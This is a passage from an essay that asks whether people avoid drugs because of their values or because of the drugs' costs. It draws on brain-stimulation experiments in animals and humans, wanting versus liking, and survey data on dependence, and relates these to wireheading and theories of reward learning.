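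He thinks the old argument still seems to apply to people, who come to value friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. This is persuasive if "reward" means a signal in the brain, but the costs reading requires only that people want to feel good, and small children already know what feeling good is like.

### A planner who adds up the costs

Suppose a planner cares only about their own reward and is deciding whether to use a drug regularly for a year. The first month would give 10 points of pleasure. Without tolerance, the year would give 120. With tolerance, suppose each month gives 80% as much pleasure as the month before:

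10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹) = 10 × (1 − 0.8¹²) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 47

Tolerance therefore lowers the plan's value by about 73 points. Damage to the planner's health and ability to enjoy other things lowers it by 40, the price of the drug by 20 and stigma by 15. A 5% chance of a criminal conviction, which would take away 200 points, lowers it by another 10. The plan is worth 120 − 73 − 40 − 20 − 15 − 10 = −38. Spending the same evenings with friends would be worth 2 points a month, or 24 over the year, so the planner refuses the drug.

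Now take the costs away one at a time, leaving each one out of all the later rows:

| Cost removed | Value of using the drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38 | Friends (24) |
| Legal risk | −28 | Friends |
| Stigma | −13 | Friends |
| Price | 7 | Friends |
| Harm | 47 | Drug |
| Tolerance | 120 | Drug |

The planner cares only about reward, yet refuses a drug that is legal, respectable and free. Abstinence after legalisation is therefore weaker evidence against the costs reading than it might seem. The order of removal also matters, because if a chemist removed only tolerance, the drug would be worth −38 + 73 = 35, and the planner would take it despite the law, the stigma, the price and the harm.

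With the same numbers, someone who looks only one month ahead could become addicted. They see 10 points of pleasure and about 1.7 points of expense. If the harm, the disgrace and any arrest come later, the drug is worth 8.3 points to them this month and their friends are worth 2. This illustrates the reply's suggestion that some people give the future too little weight.

A parent with the same tastes might also count 100 points against becoming someone who cares more about a drug than about their children. This parent refuses in every row, because even with all the other drawbacks removed the drug is worth 120 − 100 = 20, which is less than 24. The parent and the planner behave identically in the first four rows. The 100 is arbitrary, and at 90 the parent would take the drug in the last row, as the planner does, so someone can have real values that oppose a drug and still accept it if the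 terms are good enough.

The drawbacks of real drug use are also harder to add up than this, because they are linked. Tolerance often leads users to take larger doses, which cost more, and prohibition raises both the price of drugs and the risk of arrest.

### Where the readings disagree

The two readings part on five points that evidence could bear on.

| Point in dispute | If the values reading is right | If the costs reading is right |
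|---|---|---|
| How good a source of reward drugs are | Drugs can be very rewarding and people still refuse them. Most would also refuse something better. | Drugs are a poor source once the drawbacks are counted. A much better source would attract many more people. |
| What happens after exposure | A dose can create a desire that knowledge about the drug did not. People with strong competing values mostly go back to their old lives. | A dose mainly tells people how good the drug is. They continue if it turns out to be worth the costs, and most stop. |
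| What happens when access is easy | Most people with settled commitments still abstain. | Many former abstainers start, provided that the remaining costs are low. |
| How use responds to price and law | Users cut down or use more, but few committed abstainers change their minds. | Users respond, and people also start or stop using as the costs change. |
| What remains when all the costs are gone | Most people still refuse if the drug would change or replace what they care about. | Most people accept. |

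Both readings are consistent with drinkers buying less beer when the tax goes up, so a large price elasticity would do little to show which is right. Better evidence would be how many people who had never used a drug started when it became cheap, and whether they had previously said it didn't tempt them.

What people do after trying a drug is hard for either side to use as evidence. If most people stop, they may have gone back to things they value, or they may have found the drug disappointing. If many become addicted, Byrnes can say that the dose changed what they want, and a defender of the costs reading can say that they discovered how good it was. The most useful cases are people who already know what a drug feels like and receive it for reasons other than wanting it. Another dose gives them little new information, so if they come to want the drug much more, learning from reward is the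 better explanation.

Nobody can observe the case in the last row directly, because every available drug has at least one of these drawbacks. Electrical brain stimulation avoids some of them, including the need to buy each dose, and may produce a stronger reward than any drug.

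## How far drugs fall short of direct stimulation of the brain's reward system

Injected heroin travels through the blood to the whole body, so along with giving pleasure it slows breathing, causes constipation and makes many first-time users vomit. The effect fades within hours, and with regular use each dose does less. An electrode acts on a small region of the brain almost at once and stops when the current stops. After the surgery, each use costs next to nothing. Direct stimulation therefore comes closest to the much better source of reward that the two readings disagree about.

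### How the brain counteracts a drug

Tolerance and withdrawal may come from the same process. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the nervous system automatically opposes any strong feeling. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes their theory as having two processes. The a-process is the pleasure of the drug, which starts soon after the dose and weakens with repeated use. The b-process is an unpleasant reaction that starts late, fades slowly and grows with repeated use.

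Suppose a first dose gives two hours of pleasure at 10 points an hour, followed by eight hours of mild discomfort at −1 an hour. The total is 20 − 8 = 12. After months of use, the pleasure has fallen to 6 an hour and the discomfort has grown to −3, so the total is 12 − 24 = −12. Someone who still feels bad from the last dose may keep taking the drug anyway, because another dose brings two hours of relief.

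The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal think that long-term heavy use weakens the reward system and recruits the brain's stress systems, and that the brain settles into a new, worse state instead of returning to its old balance. They call this allostasis, which *The dark side of emotion* describes as "stability through change." The glossary of *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side* includes a related hypothesis, antireward, which holds that some brain systems exist to limit reward when the reward system becomes too active.

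Researchers can measure how much sensitivity the brain's reward system loses during drug withdrawal by stimulating it with an electrode. Rats in withdrawal from cocaine or opioids need a stronger current than usual before they will press a lever to receive it.

Counter-adaptation favours the view that people refuse drugs because of their drawbacks, since it makes drugs worse sources of reward even where they are free and legal. It also makes addiction poor evidence of how rewarding a drug is, because a user who can't stop may mostly be escaping discomfort that the drug caused. Electrodes might not avoid counter-adaptation completely, because if antireward systems respond to excess activity in the reward system, they should respond whether a drug or a current produces it. However, rats will press a lever for the same current at a similar rate for months, so any reaction to brief pulses is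 probably small.

### Animals that stimulate their own brains

James Olds discovered the effect by accident. He had placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and was giving it quarter-second bursts of current by pressing a hand-held button. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst.

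Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and almost stopped whenever the experimenters turned the current off.

The effect of stimulation depends heavily on where the electrode is placed. In an early survey of 76 sites in the midbrain and forebrain, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided the current at 11. The rest had no clear effect on motivation. Even neighbouring cells can differ. *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018) found that mice worked intensely to stimulate cells with one type of dopamine receptor, but were ambivalent about stimulating cells with another.

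In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats only about an hour a day to earn food by pressing a bar. When a second bar delivered current to the hypothalamus during that hour, some rats pressed it so much that they would have starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area mostly kept eating.

Popular accounts of rats that starve themselves for brain stimulation tend to leave out that the rats had only a short time to eat. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported that rats given food and stimulation around the clock kept eating. Drugs can also kill animals that have unlimited access to them. In an experiment that Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise published in 1985, nine in ten rats with unlimited intravenous cocaine died within a month, as did about a third of those with heroin.

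An electrode excites every cell and fibre near its tip, whereas optogenetics makes only chosen cells respond to light. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues used it on dopamine neurons in the midbrains of mice. A laser stimulated these neurons five seconds after a mouse pressed a lever, to imitate the delay of an injected drug. All the mice learned to press, and they soon used up their daily allowance of 80 stimulations in less than an hour. A large injection of cocaine reduced their pressing by about three-quarters, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits.

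Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, stimulated dopamine neurons in a neighbouring region. Unlike with food, the mice did not become sated. Satiety makes delicious food a weak test of reward-seeking in people, but it does not seem to limit direct stimulation.

*Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) found that mice soon pressed the lever much less once it stopped delivering the stimulating light pulses. However, when the Geneva mice returned after a month away, they pressed eagerly for the light that had signalled stimulation, although no stimulation followed. The update rule from the pizza example predicts both results. Suppose a mouse values the lever at 8 and its learning rate is 0.5. Each unrewarded press halves that value, to 4, then 2, then 1. A mouse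 that spends the month elsewhere makes no unrewarded presses, so it still values the lever at 8.

Pascoli and colleagues then gave the mice a half-second electric shock to the feet with every third stimulation. They had set the shock just strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water. Separate groups of mice worked for cocaine or sugar water under a similar rule.

| Reward | Mice tested | Kept pressing despite the shocks | Stopped | In between |
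|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation of dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Intravenous cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation of dopamine neurons may be much more addictive than any drug, perhaps because drugs also act on other targets. This would considerably strengthen the view that people refuse drugs because of their downsides. But the groups of mice were small, the laser acted faster than cocaine, and nobody knows what dose of cocaine matches a given number of light pulses. The mice working for sugar water also had as much food as they wanted, so they didn't need the sugar water they gave up.

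Later experiments have produced different percentages. When the Geneva group repeated the stimulation experiment with new mice, 60% kept going, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018). Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) used a similar method in China. In each of two groups, 6 of 20 mice kept going, and in a third group 12 of 24 did. The total, 24 of 64 (38%), is closer to the Geneva result for cocaine than to the one for stimulation.

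The persistent mice seemed to want the stimulation about as much as those that had stopped. Yang and colleagues increased the number of nose-pokes required for it in steps, from one to as many as 603, until each mouse gave up. Both groups gave up at about the same number, and they were equally sensitive to pain on a hot plate. But the shock produced less activity in the persistent mice's superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals respond to threats. When the researchers suppressed this region in one group of 20 mice, the number that persisted rose from 6 to 16.

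The Geneva group had linked persistence to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in decisions. When they suppressed it, only 5 of 16 mice persisted despite the shocks, but 14 of the same 16 did later, without the suppression. In 2018 they narrowed this down to the connection between that region and the dorsal striatum, a deeper structure involved in action. Strengthening the connection turned mice that had stopped into compulsive ones. The mice were genetically identical, and the researchers do not know why the connection was stronger in some of them to begin with.

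Human addiction may work differently from compulsion in the optogenetic mice, which seems to be driven by a decision-making region. Lüscher's *The transition to compulsion in addiction* notes that studies of people and animals taking drugs point instead to strong habits and a loss of control by the prefrontal cortex.

These experiments support part of the costs reading. Every mouse took up a precise source of reward that required little effort, and a fairly mild punishment made many of them give it up. But the experiments hardly test the values reading, because the mice had no chance to refuse before they had pressed the lever and learned what it did, and the box contained little else they might have cared about.

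### The few people who have had such electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in dozens of patients from the 1950s onwards. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred a button for the septal area and said it felt like building up to an orgasm that never came. The other, who had epilepsy, said septal stimulation felt good, but he most often pressed a button for a site in the thalamus. This made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he was frustrated that he never quite did.

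In the early 1970s another of Heath's patients, known as B-19, pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff disconnected him. Heath described him as overwhelmed by euphoria. Heath's descriptions of what his patients felt deserve some suspicion, however, because he was trying to change this man's sexual orientation at the time and his treatment of patients has since become notorious.

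Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a clearer case of compulsion in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

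This is probably the closest human parallel to the rats, and it is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that caring about other things is enough to protect a person. She did care about other things, or she would not have asked her family for help. But she had agreed to the electrode as a treatment for pain, and she learned what else it could do only by using it. By then her stored valuations had already changed. Byrnes's account of how a single dose can change what someone wants fits her better than it fits the many people who have only heard about such devices.

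Surgeons now implant electrodes in the brain mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, occasionally affects mood. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 52-year-old man who became giddy and euphoric when clinicians switched on one contact of his electrode. He felt an overwhelming need to laugh at about 3.0 volts, and it grew stronger as they raised the voltage to 3.5.

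Patients sometimes ask for stronger stimulation. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a German man who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At a high setting, he felt almost too happy. He later asked his doctors for a somewhat higher setting than the one they had chosen, to feel a bit happier in the weeks ahead, but they refused. His request looks like Byrnes's weak wireheading drive, since he asked for only a little more.

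More than 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulation, and compulsive self-stimulation seems to be very rare among them. This gives the values reading only some support, because most of these electrodes are in regions that control movement, and clinicians usually limit how far patients can change the settings.

Even a planner who cared only about reward might refuse a recreational brain implant. A healthy person who wanted one would have to find a surgeon willing to operate and accept a risk of bleeding in the brain, without knowing whether the electrode would produce pleasure, an urge to laugh or nothing at all. This weakens GeneSmith's argument that the absence of recreational implants is evidence for shard theory.

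### Wanting without liking

Olds and Milner's experiment showed that a rat will press a lever thousands of times for electrical stimulation of its brain, but not that the rat enjoys it. Most people at the time understood the experiment as a discovery about pleasure, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates liking from wanting, which people tend to assume go together. Liking is the pleasure that something gives, and wanting is the pull that makes an animal pursue it. Wanting in this technical sense may differ from what a person deliberately plans to get.

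Berridge measures how much rats like a taste by watching their faces. They lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar solution in their mouths. In another experiment, Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus with electrodes, which made rats eat more but did not make them lick their lips more at the taste of sugar. Losing dopamine seems to remove wanting and leave liking intact, while stimulation of this kind can increase wanting without adding pleasure.

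Heath's patient with the half-recovered memory may be a human example, since he kept pressing a button even though it frustrated him. Berridge has also questioned whether B-19 was enjoying himself.

Parkinson's disease provides evidence from many more people. It kills dopamine cells, and one common treatment is a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. Patients take it to move more easily, but some begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients and reported in 2010 that 17.1% of those taking an agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. According to *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*, pathological gambling in people with Parkinson's is usually a complication of their dopamine medication.

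Some of these patients also receive deep brain stimulation, which allows doctors to reduce the medication. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a 12-month study that compared such patients with others who did not have surgery. Compulsive behaviour eased soon after surgery, largely because of the lower doses, and by the end the two groups did not differ significantly. The medication therefore seems to affect compulsive behaviour more than the stimulation does.

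These patients did not take the drug for pleasure. Many of them had ignored slot machines for decades, and the machines pay out no more to people on agonists than to anyone else. The simplest explanation is that the drug made gambling more attractive by acting on the brain systems that produce wanting. This is a problem for the costs reading, since the costs of gambling had not fallen. It also shows that values offer limited protection, because people with values opposed to gambling still started to gamble once a drug had changed how their brains valued it. But about five in six patients on agonists had none of these problems. The drugs also act on receptors for hours, unlike a laser pulse that follows a particular action, so they are not a close match for wireheading.

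Other patients take the medication itself compulsively, sometimes with disabling effects on their social lives and health. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas (2011) review this condition in *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*. These patients are a better example of how someone can come to want a drug that they first took for another reason.

If Berridge is right, people use "reward" for at least three things: the strengthening of an action, the desire to do it again, and the pleasure of the result. When someone eats pizza, all three usually occur together, so the word causes little confusion. In reinforcement learning, "reward" refers only to what strengthens an action. When people explain why they would or wouldn't take heroin, they are usually talking about the pleasure.

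This makes it harder to apply the mouse experiments to human choices. The planner who added up the costs of a year's drug use counted pleasure as the benefit. If stimulating dopamine neurons mainly produces wanting, that planner has no reason to start, even if the device is cheap and harmless. They might still find it hard to stop if someone else started the stimulation. Heroin is probably different, because it acts on opioid receptors that contribute to liking as well as wanting. A device that reliably produced pleasure would be a better test of the costs reading, but the human cases do not show that anyone has built one.

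### Sweet water, company and Rat Park

In most drug experiments, an animal can take the drug or do without. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) instead let rats choose between an infusion of cocaine and a drink of water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine, and larger doses of cocaine did not change their preference.

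According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, the rats had sampled both options repeatedly, so they knew what they were giving up, and they kept the same preference through 15 days of training. The cocaine also clearly affected them. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes later experiments in which researchers required up to 16 times as many responses for sweet water as for cocaine, to find the point at which each rat would switch. They concluded that cocaine is worth less than sweet water to most rats.

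Rats do not worry about prison or disgrace, and presumably cannot foresee years of poor health. Most still passed up cocaine for a good alternative, so cocaine seems to be a fairly weak reward by comparison, even without most of the drawbacks that deter people. This strongly supports the costs reading's claim that drugs are poor sources of reward. It does not show that rats have anything like human values, because they would make the same choice if they were only picking the better of two immediate rewards.

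Heroin may compete with sweet rewards better than cocaine does. In 2013, Lenoir and others from the same laboratory reported that rats given long daily access to heroin chose it more often over a sweet alternative. Because the puzzle about human refusal mainly concerns heroin, we should not rely too heavily on the 94% figure for cocaine.

Another rat's company can be even more attractive than sugar. In experiments published in 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to a second rat for a minute. Rats that had been taking methamphetamine, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction, almost always chose the other rat. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a similar experiment with cocaine in 2021, in which rats chose company every time unless it came after a long delay or with a punishment.

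The rats in the 2018 experiments lived alone between sessions, which probably made company more valuable to them. People don't usually refuse heroin because they are that short of company. But if a delay is enough to make rats choose a drug over company, their preference depends on the terms of the offer, as the costs reading predicts. A defender of the values reading can answer that people are much better than rats at acting for the sake of a friend they will see next week.

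In experiments reviewed in *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, rewarding social contact also reduced cocaine and heroin taking in rats that already used the drugs, even those with long histories of use. More recently, *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* tested whether time with young rats would reduce drug-seeking in rats trained on cocaine or heroin. It also identified the neurons that were active during this contact and found that rats would work to stimulate those neurons directly.

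This last result complicates the contrast between friends and reward, because an animal can apparently get some of what makes company attractive without any company. A separate question, more directly relevant to wireheading, is whether the animal would prefer the stimulation to real companions.

The company of other animals does not always make drugs less attractive. El Rawas and Venniro (2022), in *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction*, point out that social stress and peer pressure increase drug use. The person who offers someone their first dose is often a friend.

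The best-known experiment on living conditions is Rat Park, which the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues ran at Simon Fraser University in Canada in the late 1970s. Some rats lived alone in small cages, while others lived together in a large wooden enclosure with nesting material and objects to explore. Both groups could drink plain water or a sweetened morphine solution, and the caged rats drank far more morphine. Alexander concluded that isolation and confinement had caused much of the drug-taking by laboratory animals.

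Attempts to replicate the effect of richer housing on morphine drinking have had mixed results. In 1996, Bruce Petrie reported that he had not been able to reproduce it, and suggested that genetic differences between the rats might explain this. In a 2019 review, Suzanne Gage and Harry Sumnall pointed to small samples and problems with the original measurements, but also to later experiments in which richer housing did reduce drug-taking, which leaves the general idea better supported than the original result.

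Rat Park is therefore weak evidence for the popular claim that contented animals and people are safe from drugs. Its rats also had to drink bitter morphine, which sugar only partly disguised, rather than receiving it directly into the blood. This is a slow and unpleasant way to take an opioid, so even a fairly dull alternative might compete with it.

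## How often a first use leads to dependence

Roughly one in four people who have tried heroin have at some point been dependent on it. This estimate comes from US household surveys, in which interviewers ask people which drugs they have taken and what happened afterwards. It is lower than popular warnings about heroin suggest. But few people try heroin, and those who do differ from other people in ways that affect whether they become dependent.

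### Two surveys and their methods

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) analysed interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. It counted people as dependent on a drug if they met at least three of nine criteria from the diagnostic manual of the time, and estimated the share of each drug's users who had ever been dependent. An estimated 75.6% of the population had smoked and 24.1% had been dependent on tobacco, which means 31.9% of those who had smoked became dependent.

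This method counts only dependence that has already developed. A 19-year-old who started smoking last year and is not yet dependent is counted as a non-dependent user, even if they become dependent by 40. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) accounts for this with survival analysis, which estimates the risk in each year after first use and then combines the yearly risks.

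Suppose 100 people try a drug and 10 become dependent within a year. Researchers interview 40 of the other 90 at the end of that year and have no later data on them. Of the remaining 50, 5 become dependent in the second year. Dividing cases by users gives 15%. Among the people researchers could observe, the risk was 10% in each year, so survival analysis estimates the two-year probability at 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

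The table compares the two sets of results. The ten-year figures come from a passage of the later paper that Drug Policy Facts reproduces.

| Drug | Dependent by the time of the interview (Anthony and colleagues) | Dependent within ten years of first use (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Ever dependent, projected over a lifetime (same paper) | Years until half of the cases appear (same paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
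| Tobacco | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Heroin | 23.1% | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

The surveys' estimates are nearly the same for cannabis and fairly close for cocaine. Most people who become dependent on either drug do so within a few years. The estimates differ more for alcohol and most for tobacco, where dependence takes longest to appear. This pattern would result if the surveys interviewed some users before they became dependent.

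The tobacco gap is probably also due to how the studies defined a user. Anthony and colleagues took their count of smokers from a separate survey that included anyone who had smoked even once. The later study had 55 nicotine users for every 100 drinkers, compared with 83 in the earlier one, so it probably left out many people who had smoked only a few cigarettes. The 67.5% is also a projection. Data on a smoker's fortieth year can only come from people who started long ago, and today's new smokers may become dependent at different rates.

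Cigarettes give a much milder pleasure than heroin or cocaine, yet smokers are the most likely to become dependent. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, at ten puffs each, takes 200 small doses, and each is a chance for reward to strengthen the habit. If people refuse drugs to avoid the consequences, they have less reason to refuse cigarettes, which are legal and usually take decades to kill. The same is true if they refuse drugs to protect what they value, because a smoker can hold down a job and look after their children. The ranking is evidence only against the idea that the most pleasant drug should make the most people dependent.

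People may also get hooked on nicotine in much less than 27 years. A contented young smoker may go decades without trying to stop or falling ill, and until then may not meet enough of the criteria for dependence. The diagnosis can also miss contented users of other drugs. Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016) found in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* that only 15.1% of daily drinkers and 18.8% of daily cannabis users met the criteria for dependence in the past year. Some of the others may be seeking reward successfully, so a low rate of dependence does not mean that reward has little influence on people.

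### Newer estimates for heroin

The 1994 estimate for heroin is based on few users, and its margin of error is about 12% to 34%. Two later surveys gave 28% and 25%, and Drug Policy Facts quotes a pooled estimate of 26% for all three.

All three surveys leave out users who died before they could be interviewed. Anthony and colleagues interviewed 64 heroin users among 2,242 people aged 35 to 44, but only 13 among 1,462 people aged 45 to 54. Just one of the 13 had ever been dependent, and the researchers suspected that many others had died. Suppose 100 people try heroin and 30 become dependent. If 10 of those 30 and 1 of the other 70 die before the survey, interviewers will find 20 dependent people among 89 users, or 22% rather than 30%.

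Olga Santiago Rivera, James Anthony and colleagues reduced this problem by studying more than 1,000 people who had first used heroin within the previous year. Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018) explains that people are less likely to die or go to prison in so short a time, and that they remember the period better. The researchers estimated that between 23% and 38% had already become dependent. The lifetime risk for a group can't be lower than its first-year risk, so the older lifetime figures are probably too low, unless heroin use has become riskier. In some recent years the estimate reached nearly 50% to 60%, but the study averaged only about 70 new users a year, so any single year's figure is unreliable.

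Estimates of dependence are much higher among current users. *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives annual rates for 2011 to 2013 of 2.6 heroin users per 1,000 people and 1.9 people with heroin abuse or dependence per 1,000. If everyone with the diagnosis had used heroin that year, 73% of users had heroin abuse or dependence. This count leaves out most people who tried heroin and stopped. Someone who uses heroin for ten years is a current user in ten annual surveys, compared with one survey for someone who tries it for a weekend.

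Cocaine shows the same pattern. In the survey that Cougle and colleagues analysed, 23.9% of people who had used cocaine in the past year were dependent. Among weekly users the share was 49.9%, although there were only 58 of them. Frequent doses may well cause dependence, but people who find cocaine unusually rewarding are also more likely to take it every week.

### The people who try drugs

Becoming dependent takes two steps, trying a drug and continuing to use it. Of the 2.2% of Americans who have ever used heroin, 26% became dependent, which is about 0.6% of the population. Almost all of the other 99.4% never tried it. Survey figures on dependence among users are a poor guide to how these people would respond to heroin, because people who try illicit drugs are not a random sample of the population.

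*Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* cites a survey in which adults were more likely to start using illicit drugs if they had suffered abuse as children, had relatives with drug or alcohol problems, or had a mood disorder, a personality disorder or an alcohol use disorder. Being unmarried was linked both to starting and, among users of cannabis or cocaine, to becoming dependent.

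The effect on the estimates could be very large. Imagine 1,000 people, 100 of whom are vulnerable. If they tried heroin, the vulnerable people would each have a 40% risk of dependence and the other 900 a 5% risk. Suppose that 20 of the vulnerable people and 9 of the others try it. On average, about 8.5 of these 29 users would become dependent, so a survey would find a rate of about 29%. If all 1,000 tried heroin, about 40 of the vulnerable people and 45 of the others would become dependent, a rate of 8.5%.

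Selection could also have the opposite effect. Some people avoid a drug because they suspect they would like it too much, perhaps after watching a parent drink. If many people abstain for this reason, the average person's risk is higher than the surveys suggest.

Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent* reports that the share of Americans who had ever used heroin rose from 0.33% in 2001–02 to 1.61% in 2012–13, while the share of these users who had ever had a heroin use disorder (abuse or dependence) fell from 63% to 43%. This fits the idea that early users were unusually vulnerable and that heroin later reached people who were less at risk, although many of the new users had also had less time to develop a disorder.

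People who keep using a drug do not always enjoy the first dose. *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* reports that 65% of the opioid-dependent patients who answered a question about their first use remembered it as uncomfortable. Nearly all became dependent within a year anyway. In the earlier example of what one dose changes, by contrast, the first dose was highly rewarding. The patients who recalled discomfort must have had other reasons to take a second dose, unless the drug reinforced their drug-taking without giving them pleasure. Their memories may also be unreliable, and the study could not include people who disliked opioids and never took them again.

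### Opioids prescribed after surgery or an emergency

Patients who receive opioids for pain usually did not set out to try them, so they are closer to a sample of ordinary people taking a first dose. In 2017, Chad Brummett and colleagues reported on about 36,000 American adults who had surgery and had not been taking opioids beforehand. About 6% filled an opioid prescription between three and six months after surgery, compared with 0.4% of a group who had no surgery. The rate was nearly the same after minor and major surgery, which suggests that lingering pain from the operation was not the only cause. Smokers and people with a history of alcohol or drug problems were more likely to keep filling prescriptions.

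Filling a prescription doesn't mean a patient is dependent, however. Gabriel Brat and colleagues studied more than a million surgical patients and reported in 2018 that about 0.6% later had a recorded diagnosis of opioid dependence, abuse or overdose. Doctors fail to record many cases, so the true figure must be higher. Each refill of the original prescription was associated with a 44% higher rate of these diagnoses, but patients who ask for refills may already differ from those who don't.

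Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found a way round that difficulty. Patients who go to an emergency department rarely choose their doctor, and some doctors prescribe opioids far more often than colleagues in the same hospital. In a 2017 study of older Americans, frequent prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of patients and infrequent prescribers to 7.3%. Over the next year, 1.51% of the frequent prescribers' patients became long-term users, with at least 180 days' supply, compared with 1.16% of the others. The extra long-term use divided by the extra prescribing is

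(1.51 − 1.16) / (24.1 − 7.3) ≈ 0.02

or about one long-term user for every 48 patients who received an opioid because of the doctor they happened to see.

This is far below the 26% for heroin, but selection does not explain all of the difference. Tablets act more slowly than an injection, most patients take them for only a few days, and someone in pain may value the relief without noticing much pleasure. Some long-term users were also still in pain. The low rate rules out the simplest version of the view that reward captures the learner, in which a few doses of any opioid are enough to capture almost anyone. The patients who did continue are harder to explain on the other readings, because many of them would presumably never have sought an opioid.

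Several of the usual deterrents were missing for these patients, since insurance paid for most of the drugs, a doctor approved of them and nobody risked arrest. If those deterrents were the main thing holding people back, one might expect more patients to have asked for further supplies. But patients who wanted to continue after their doctor stopped renewing the prescription faced the usual deterrents again.

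### How many dependent people stop

Most people who become dependent on an illegal drug stop by about the age of 30, according to *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013). It draws on figures from *Probability and predictors of remission* (Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues, 2010) for people in a national survey who had ever been dependent. Half of those dependent on cocaine were in remission within 4 years, meaning that they had gone at least a year without meeting the criteria for dependence. The figure was 6 years for cannabis and 16 for alcohol.

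Heyman found that a constant rate of quitting fitted the data closely. Half of the people dependent on cocaine recover within 4 years, which means that about 16% of those still dependent recover each year. After ten years, about 18% are still dependent. For alcohol, the yearly rate is about 4%, and 65% are still dependent after ten years. Dependence on illegal drugs typically begins at about 20, which is why much of it is over by 30.

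The idea that people quit because of a drug's drawbacks explains the difference between alcohol and cocaine well, since drinkers can buy alcohol cheaply and legally and so have fewer reasons to stop. The constant recovery rate is a problem for the idea that reward keeps strengthening the desire for a drug the longer someone uses it. People who had been dependent for ten years were as likely to recover in the next year as those who had been dependent for two. If anything, the rate should have fallen, because people who find quitting easy leave the group first. A roughly constant rate could still occur if a learner's desire for the drug reached its maximum early.

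According to Heyman, people who quit cite money, fear of the courts, and the wish to be better parents and stop embarrassing their families. Fear of arrest fits the view that people quit to avoid bad consequences, and concern for one's children fits the view that they quit because of their values. But most people have several reasons at once, and they may give a researcher the most respectable one. Only 16% of the people who were dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, so most who recover probably do so without professional help.

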